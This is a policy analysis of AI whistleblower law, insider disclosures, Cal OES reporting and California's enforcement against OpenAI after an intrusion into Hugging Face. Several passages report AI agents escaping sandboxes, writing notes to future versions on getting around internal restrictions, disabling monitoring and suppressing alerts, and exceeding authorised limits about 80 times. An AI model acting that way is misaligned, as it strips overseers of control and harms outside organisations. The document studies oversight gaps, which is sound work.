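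The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Courts have looked at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A documented flaw that could soon disable a hospital's computers would probably qualify, even if it threatened far fewer than 50 people, but a vague fear that AI will end badly would not. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. SB 53 uses almost the same words but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, so its much higher threshold still applies.

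The difference between Grassley's bill and SB 53 would have mattered before the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose one of the on-call staff had objected to letting the evaluation continue on 27 June, when agents were already behaving suspiciously, and had then warned a federal agency. Under Grassley's bill, that person could have argued that OpenAI was failing to respond to a specific danger of a cyberattack. SB 53 would have protected them only if they were a covered employee and had reason to expect a disaster far larger than the intrusion.

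Grassley's bill protects reports about a failure to respond to a danger but does not mention reports about the danger alone. An employer could argue that an employee who went to a regulator on the day of a discovery had reported too early, because the company had not yet failed to respond. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, which reduces the problem, but Congress could remove it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

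An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. Companies could not make employees waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

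In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

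The Great American AI Act draft would have protected a narrower range of reports. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with the same double back pay. On that description, an employee who reported a danger that broke no federal law would have had no protection. But the draft would have created new duties for developers, so there would have been more violations to report.

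It might also have overridden SB 53's special protection for covered employees, because that protection applies only to frontier AI developers. California's general rule would probably have survived, since the Office of Representative Trahan lists generally applicable laws among the exceptions.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained no whistleblower protection. The omission was odd because the bill's incident-reporting system would have accepted submissions from the public, including employees. California's general whistleblower rule would have partly filled the gap because it covers violations of federal statutes. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could have reported a breach of the Act to the Commerce Department with state protection, but a colleague in a state with weaker law might have had none.

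The July bill would also have weakened SB 53's employee protections indirectly. If it had displaced California's duties on incident reporting and transparency, employees could no longer have reported breaches of those duties. Covered employees might have kept their right to report catastrophic dangers, because the bill's override did not mention whistleblowers.

As far as their published terms show, all these federal proposals protect only disclosures to the authorities or inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals get most things right but do not yet address the full range of pressures on people in the industry. One such pressure is the risk of losing equity. Double back pay is generous to someone paid mostly in salary, but an AI company employee may have far more at stake in shares, and would have to recover that loss through the bill's general provision on compensation.

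### European protection and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a much wider group than California law. It applies to employees, contractors, shareholders, managers, volunteers and former workers, and also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. People need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to an authority.

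Unlike California, the EU sometimes protects workers who publicly disclose breaches of EU law. A worker may go to a journalist if earlier reports to the authorities did not lead to appropriate action in time, or if there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public interest.

The main limit is that a report must concern a violation of the law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applied the directive to reports of violations of the Act, but the directive still does not cover reports about a dangerous model that breaks no rule, or about a faster pace of research, which is not a violation. The AI Act may not cover a model that a developer keeps entirely for its own research, so an employee who revealed such a model might have no violation to report.

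The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the encrypted system lets officials send follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. SB 53's external channels have nothing comparable. The attorney general's hotline must, though, keep a caller's identity confidential during the first review, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis.

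Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, which creates a gap between the two systems. A San Francisco engineer could use the European tool to report a violation of the AI Act. But California's general rule covers violations of local, state and federal law, and the AI Office is not a US federal authority. The engineer might therefore give useful information to the regulator best able to act on it but have little protection at home.

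| Law or proposal | Contractors | Danger that breaks no law | Disclosure to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general rule | Mostly not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Catastrophic dangers, reported by covered employees | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment | Covered | Covered if the company fails to respond appropriately | Not covered |
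| Great American AI Act draft | Covered | Apparently not covered | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| EU directive | Covered | Mostly not covered | Covered in some circumstances |

### What company policies can add

A company can promise more than the law requires, for example by protecting contractors, accepting reports about dangers below the catastrophic threshold, or letting staff speak to a named outside evaluator. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

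Anthropic's promise on public criticism covers conduct that California law doesn't address. Its reporting process also covers breaches that matter for research-led progress, such as a failure to act when AI speeds up research past a threshold. But the company can rewrite its policy, and it has an interest in the outcome of any complaint. An unpublished policy is worse, because prospective employees can't compare it with a competitor's and the public can't tell whether the company has weakened it.

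Large developers could use SB 53 to make their promises not to retaliate binding, by putting them in the safety frameworks they must publish and follow. Breaking such a promise would then arguably be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, a hundred times the general penalty for retaliation. Any employee could also report it as a breach of law. A company confident in its own policy would lose little by doing this.

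### The case for limits

AI companies asked for limits on whistleblower protections because they feared bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections. Gandhi said the aim was to balance these concerns with protecting the public.

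The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the existing rule was enough, because illegality is a clear standard, whereas researchers may disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous. It also said that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects people who report dangers to public safety, but that law mainly protects reports of shareholder fraud and securities violations. The argument about clarity has more merit, because companies need to know which disclosures they must tolerate and employees need to know which are safe to make. Protecting only reports of illegality provides that clarity, but it leaves out most of the new risks that a frontier model could create.

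National security is the strongest reason to restrict who may receive a disclosure. An employee who published details of how an unreleased model breaks into networks, or how its developer guards the weights, could help an attacker while trying to warn the public. SB 53 already makes concessions to national security by excluding lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and by not applying where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The second exception could leave employees unprotected without their knowing it, because few engineers will have read their employer's contracts with the Defense Department. Grassley's bill protects only lawful acts, so it would not excuse an illegal leak of classified information, but it would let an employee lawfully take a national security concern to Congress or a federal agency.

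These objections apply much less to confidential reports to the government. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. A mistaken report to a few officials does far less damage than a mistaken newspaper story. Europe's compromise is to allow public disclosure mainly when the authorities have failed to act or danger is imminent. That rule would preserve most of the secrecy companies legitimately need.

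Trade secrets also don't justify excluding contractors from whistleblower protection. A red-teamer hired to attack a company's unreleased model already knows what the model can do. Removing that person's protection makes them less likely to tell the attorney general, without reducing what they know or could leak.

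## Whether employees speak up in practice

Legal protection helps only if people who know something come forward. Staff at AI companies have spoken out repeatedly since 2024, but their best-known statements mainly told the public how worried insiders were. Most of the specific facts came from anonymous sources, usually after the damage was done. The public record is also incomplete, since it would not include an employee's confidential report to California's attorney general.

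### What OpenAI's exit terms revealed in 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or lose nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares already earned). Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Outsiders learned that the agreement existed, and that the silence of people who had left earlier was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

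In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter gave lawmakers useful information about contracts but did not reveal any particular incident. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). This was a well-informed opinion about the company's priorities, but outsiders could not check it.

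### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

The most valuable disclosure so far concerns management's response to a warning from employees. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

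The emails establish that the warning existed, but the claim that no extra security followed rests on the employees' account. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. No official report had disclosed what executives knew beforehand or why they pressed on. The employees had spoken up in time but only to people inside the company, and the story did not come out until 29 September, eleven weeks after the intrusion.

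Another insider spoke to TIME within days of OpenAI's first announcement. This person said that the intrusion looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had already described one earlier sandbox escape. The employee indicated that there had been others, but gave no number, dates or measure of severity. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest that Congress ask every developer how often its internal models exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed.

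Reuters' sources were more specific, describing notes, apparently written by an agent for future versions of itself, that explained how to get around internal restrictions. They also said that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. OpenAI told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The notes sound much like the improvised message board that OpenAI described on 26 August, so the leak probably made part of the story public about a month before OpenAI did.

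### Dismissals that outsiders cannot judge

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who, a few weeks earlier, had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that the objections played no part. The executive denies the discrimination. Nobody disputes the order of events, but it does not show what caused the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself sends a message to the remaining staff.

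The same problem arose in October, on a subject closer to incident reporting. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside review. The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026):

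| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Dismissed for talking too much to outside safety organisations; never shared the company's intellectual property | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Korbak | Told verbally that the reason was communication with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
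| Wang | Dismissed over access to an executive's inbox, which had once been needed for work and which the IT department never removed | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

OpenAI may be right about the misconduct, since an employer can have good evidence and good reasons not to publish it. METR declined to comment. Even if the dismissals were fair, they could deter other staff from speaking up. Korbak's job involved telling an outside evaluator about a security incident, so it must sometimes have been hard to distinguish doing that job from leaking. Colleagues who can't see the evidence can't tell what the company counts as leaking.

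Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said in an open letter that communications about their firing had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Nobody has measured this effect, and the researchers reporting it are parties to the dispute. The public learned about strained relations between OpenAI and outside researchers, but very little about the safety of OpenAI's models.

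### The September resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got more than 115 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when its shares vest (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing, although Coxon still holds equity in a competitor, OpenAI.

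Others quickly followed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, cited Coxon's resignation as the reason for saying more now. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

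These statements contain little that an official could investigate. Coxon told Mills of no case in which Anthropic had compromised safety, but worried about what competitive pressure would do later. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warned that a company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, without the public ever knowing, but did not allege that either had happened. Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned earlier, in February, with a letter that warned "the world is in peril" but gave no reason for leaving, CNN (2026) reported.

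These people may have known of nothing serious that their employers had hidden, or confidentiality agreements may have kept them from giving details, and a reader can't tell which from a resignation letter.

### What research on fraud and workplace safety has found

Corporate fraud has better data, because researchers can start from known cases and trace who exposed each one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) for 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). At nearly all of these companies, some employees must have known about the fraud, yet most of the frauds came to light another way.

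The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 frauds worldwide, many of them far smaller. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 52% of the tips, so employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the frauds. Both sources leave out undiscovered frauds, so they may overstate how often insiders speak up.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to speak up. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

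In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created a similar programme for securities fraud. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties when these exceed $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies already exposed to it under state laws. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely.

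Retaliation is common, though hard to measure. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties significantly changed. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, the share of American workers who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. Employers probably did not become that much harsher in three years, so neither figure is very reliable.

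Employees appear more likely to speak up when losing their job would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used increases in US states' unemployment benefits as a natural experiment and found that workers sent more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency after benefits rose. Unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of what an AI researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares could lose.

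Reports of fraud are also easier to reward than reports of research-led progress, because fraud is illegal and the fines can fund the rewards. A sudden increase in research speed may break no law, and then no fine would fund a reward. Neither SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's bill offers one.

### How many informed people it takes

Suppose *n* employees know about a danger, and each will tell an outsider with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

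| Chance that each person speaks | 10 people know | 50 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of disclosing it, a secret shared by 200 people will almost certainly come out, while one shared by ten probably won't. For a 90% chance of disclosure, each person's chance of speaking must be about 1.1% in a group of 200 and about 21% in a group of ten.

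The formula leaves out time, and a breach at OpenAI shows why it matters. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* reports that management told employees at an all-hands meeting that April but decided not to tell the public. Although much of the company knew, the press did not report the breach until July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting.

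If 300 people were at the meeting and each was equally likely to talk in any given month, a wait of 15 months would suggest a monthly chance of about one in 4,500 per person. At that rate, if only ten people had known, the expected wait would have been 450 months, or more than 37 years. One leak can't establish a rate, and staff would presumably talk sooner about something more dangerous than a stolen discussion thread. But in this model, a group one-thirtieth the size takes thirty times as long on average to produce its first disclosure, whatever the rate is.

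Employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, because they hear the same reassurances from management and see the same people dismissed. Suppose a company is equally likely to be open, in which case each person speaks up with probability 4%, or fearful, in which case nobody does. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 200 people speaks up falls from 98% to about 50%, because extra people add nothing in the fearful company. For ten people, it falls only from 18% to 17%. If one dismissal can frighten everybody at once, a large staff therefore gives much less assurance that someone will speak up than the simple formula implies.

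The link can also work the other way, as when Coxon's resignation encouraged Benton to say more. People who speak up later add weight to a claim, but someone still has to make it first. People may also stay quiet because they assume a colleague will speak, which is harder to assume in a team of ten. If the smaller team raised each person's probability of speaking up from 2% to 5%, the chance of disclosure would rise from 18% to 40%, still below half.

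### Fewer witnesses on the research-led path

Research-led progress would probably reduce the number of employees who know how the research is going. If AI systems design and run most experiments, each one needs fewer people. A company that sees its pace of research as its main advantage also has good commercial reasons to limit who can see figures on that pace.

Even people with full access may not know what is happening. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. If a thousand employees have permission to open a log but only three have read it, *n* in the formula is three.

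Some facts will stay widely known for longer than others. Since the July staff statement on pacing automated AI development, it is widely known that research is accelerating in general, but knowledge of particular events could more easily become limited to a few people. Perhaps eight people would know that an unreleased model had disabled its monitoring on a given night, or that executives had decided to continue a test afterwards. Outsiders would most need employees to report facts like these, because resignations and open letters tend not to include them.

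The people who remain may be unusually willing to speak. Fortune reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, and Benton writes that many safety researchers want to do what is right for the world. But a group's chance of disclosure may depend heavily on one person. If nine people would each speak with probability 1% and a tenth with probability 20%, the chance that at least one speaks is about 27%. If the tenth person resigns in protest before the dangerous event, that chance drops to about 9%.

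Departures like Benton's give METR someone who knows which questions to ask, but they also leave Anthropic with one fewer potential witness to whatever happens next. Benton says that some safety staff feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Their worry is reasonable as far as disclosure is concerned, since less conscientious replacements would probably be less likely to report problems.

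### Are leaks and resignations enough?

A sceptic could argue that legal protection is unnecessary because so much has become public without it. OpenAI yielded to Kokotajlo because of press coverage, with little help from the law. Anonymous staff told reporters about the earlier escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and the Times obtained internal emails. Coxon reached a far larger audience than a complaint to a state agency would have. Legal protection also hasn't prevented retaliation in other industries.

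All of this is true, and it is a good reason not to expect a statute to raise a 2% chance to 20%. But leaks have mostly come late. The public learned of the 2023 breach 15 months later, and of the ignored emails only after the intrusion made OpenAI's security a major news story. Journalists have less reason to pursue a warning about monitoring before anything has gone wrong, and a company can easily contradict an unnamed source.

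Details that could help an attacker are also safer in a confidential report to an official than in a leak. Such a protected route may suit the people, probably the majority, who would never resign or talk to the press.

The most instructive case is that of the two employees who identified the weakness months before the intrusion and emailed OpenAI's executives about it. SB 53 might not have protected them if they had taken the same warning to the attorney general. Nobody knows whether they would have used a broader right to report, but it would have made the most difference to people like them.

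## What authorities can do with a report, and how fast

A report only helps if the official who receives it understands it and has the power to respond. In California that official works at Cal OES, an agency that mostly deals with disasters and the 9-1-1 system. SB 53 specifies in some detail what Cal OES must collect but gives it little power to act on what it learns.

### Two posts and a portal

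Developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES presents as part of its Cybersecurity Integration Center. The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 to run the system in the financial year starting in July 2026, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same page lists a slightly larger proposal, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. SB 53 had been in force for six months by July. The bill's fiscal analysis left out Cal OES's costs because the Legislature had amended the bill so late.

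Two people can probably read everything that comes in. If five large developers each send four summaries a year, one arrives about every two and a half weeks, and few incidents meet the threshold for a report. Judging the summaries is much harder. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to assess one company's research speed, even with access to internal data. Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53.

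SB 53 limits what these officials can do. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the act sets no deadline and doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries. The act gives the agency no power to demand a missing detail, inspect a company's systems, order a pause or impose a fine. If a summary looks worrying, an official can ask the company to explain, but the company can decline.

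### Who learns what, and when

| Who | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Covered employees' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | If the attorney general passes them on |
| Attorney general | If Cal OES passes them on | No stated route | On arrival |
| Governor, Legislature and federal government | If either office passes them on | No stated route | If either office passes them on |
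| The public and other developers | Anonymised yearly figures from January 2027 | Nothing | Anonymised yearly figures from January 2027 |

The gap in the third column affects enforcement because only the attorney general can penalise a company for a missing or misleading summary, but SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES share summaries with the attorney general. The act leaves open whether a state lawyer investigating the company would qualify as someone with a "specific need to know". SB 53 also sets up no way to warn other developers. If one company reported that its agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, Cal OES would have no duty to alert the others, whereas NASA sends alerts about aviation hazards to whoever can fix them.

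Cal OES's first annual report to the Legislature and the governor is due on 1 January 2027. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read it. Each report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027 and reports it on time, the public may first see it a year later, as part of a total in the next report.

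A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell below the threshold, that companies failed to report, or that Cal OES had not finished its reviews. If the total were one, most readers would guess which company it was, because there are so few developers.

Outsiders can find out little in the meantime, as an event at OpenAI shows. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's later lawsuit against the company cites this (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The event fits SB 53's clause on deceiving the developer better than the Hugging Face intrusion did, although OpenAI could still argue that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report with Cal OES, but a journalist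 would have no right to see it or even to learn whether it existed.

### How much research a delay hides

If research runs at *k* times its former pace, a delay of *d* days hides as much progress as used to take *k* × *d* days.

| Delay | Hidden at the old pace (*k* = 1) | Hidden at *k* = 2 | Hidden at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (incidents in New York and Illinois) | 3 days | 6 days | 30 days |
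| 15 days (incidents in California) | 15 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| 90 days (internal-use summaries) | 90 days | 180 days | 900 days |
| 365 days (annual report) | 365 days | 730 days | 3,650 days |

If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap between quarterly summaries contains what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it contains about two and a half years' worth, and the gap between annual reports contains ten. To keep the gap as small as it used to be with quarterly reports, a company would have to report every 90/*k* days, where *k* is the speedup. That is every 45 days at *k* = 2 and every nine days at *k* = 10. Nobody can write a careful risk assessment every nine days, but a company could send a few standard measurements automatically each week and a full assessment each quarter, or send an update whenever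 a new model replaced its best internal one.

The formula is crude and can overstate or understate how far behind officials are. For a regular report, the table gives the worst case, which is the day before the next report arrives. If each report were up to date on arrival, officials would be only 45 days behind on average. But real reports are already out of date when they arrive. Suppose a developer starts using a new model on 5 January, finishes assessing it in late February, sends its summary on 31 March, and an official reads it on 30 April. The official is then 115 days behind, or 230 at *k* = 2.

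The value of *k* is also uncertain and may change. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so 90 days could hide between 117 and 270 days of progress at the old rate. If the pace rose steadily from two to four times the old rate during the quarter, the total would also be 270 days. Days of progress don't measure danger, since months of work might only make a model cheaper to run, while one training run might produce a model that can break into a power grid. The formula also assumes that the report is complete and true.

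For incidents, the relevant speed is how quickly the agents act, not *k*. The attack on Hugging Face lasted just over two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Agents working at that speed could have repeated the attack about seven times before a 15-day deadline expired.

The largest delay comes after the report. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations for a stronger law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. An ordinary California bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the intrusion. At *k* = 2, about three years of progress at the old pace would occur in that time.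 By comparison, cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 days.

Shorter deadlines therefore help much more if an official already has the power to act. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state of California be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Officials could not enforce that cap without knowing how fast each company's research was moving, and SB 53 does not require companies to tell them.

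### Enforcement against OpenAI

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for any large frontier developer. The penalty covers failing to report an incident, making misleading statements, breaching the company's own framework, and failing to send a summary.

The attorney general first has to learn that something is wrong. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's own suspicions.

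In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made an early complaint under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could make its case because the framework and the model were both public. If OpenAI had kept the model internal, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the framework. The dispute also depended on how to interpret the framework, which OpenAI had written and could change.

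The Hugging Face intrusion drew a much stronger response. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although it was a research prototype used only inside the company. The wording may just be loose, but SB 53 imposes different duties for released and internal models, so officials enforcing such a law have to tell them apart.

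California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the acknowledgement.

Bonta's suit rests on two general laws. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public, and that it violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His announcement does not mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could count as an illegal practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies resembles a claim under SB 53's rule on safety frameworks. But neither announced ground depends on the duty to report incidents, which a Cal OES official had already said the intrusion did not trigger.

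It also offered better remedies. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine. In the new case, Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them, repay money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The fines may be the least important of these remedies. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If each counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, though the state could also count misleading statements to customers and reach a far larger sum. Eighty violations of SB 53 could cost up to $80 million, but most of these incidents were probably not reportable under it.

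Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the complaint is accurate, Bonta's office had spent weeks using subpoenas and still lacked a usable list of incidents. A broader reporting duty could have supplied one as the incidents happened.

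General law also helps only when someone outside the company can see the danger. Bonta opened the investigation because agents had attacked another company and OpenAI had admitted it. If the agents had taken over only OpenAI's own research cluster and OpenAI had said nothing, there would probably have been no subpoena and no count of 80.

### Why a summary cannot be checked from outside

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. The phrase entered California's AI policy through *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom's expert group wrote. The law as passed provides little for verification. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen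 the organisations that evaluate and assess AI, and that it still has design choices to make, including how to sort incoming incident reports.

Suppose a summary states that a company's best internal model cannot complete an attack on a well-defended network. An official could compare this claim with the company's public models and last quarter's summary, but neither comparison would reveal that the internal model is now much more capable. Running the test would, but the official has no access to the model and so may be unable to tell whether the summary is true.

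| Added measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents | A company that measured nothing | Wrong or selective measurements |
| Independent auditors | Claims that the company's own records contradict | Events the company never recorded |
| Investigative powers | Documents the company would not volunteer | Problems nobody suspects |
| Government evaluators inside companies | New abilities and failures, within days | Whatever the company keeps them away from |

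Minimum content requirements take the least effort of these and make the others more effective, because auditors need specific claims to check, such as a score on a named test. They can test almost nothing in a statement like "Risk remains low."

Auditors would do better to sample the alerts that staff have dismissed than to sample runs at random. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found about one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 2% chance of finding an incident, and would have to read about 140,000 for a 95% chance. But if staff dismissed all 500 alerts that a company's monitoring raised in a year, and 25 of them should have gone to the state, an auditor who rechecked 100 at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

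That method fails if agents can switch off the alerts, as OpenAI's agents did. An auditor would also need network records that the agents could not alter, and the company would have to keep them. SB 53 requires developers to keep material redacted from published documents for five years, but it has no retention rule for the logs behind an incident report or a summary.

California now has part of an auditing system, but SB 53 does not require an audit. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for audits under any state statute. The standards have little to apply to until the Legislature adds an audit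 requirement. Newsom's November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment.

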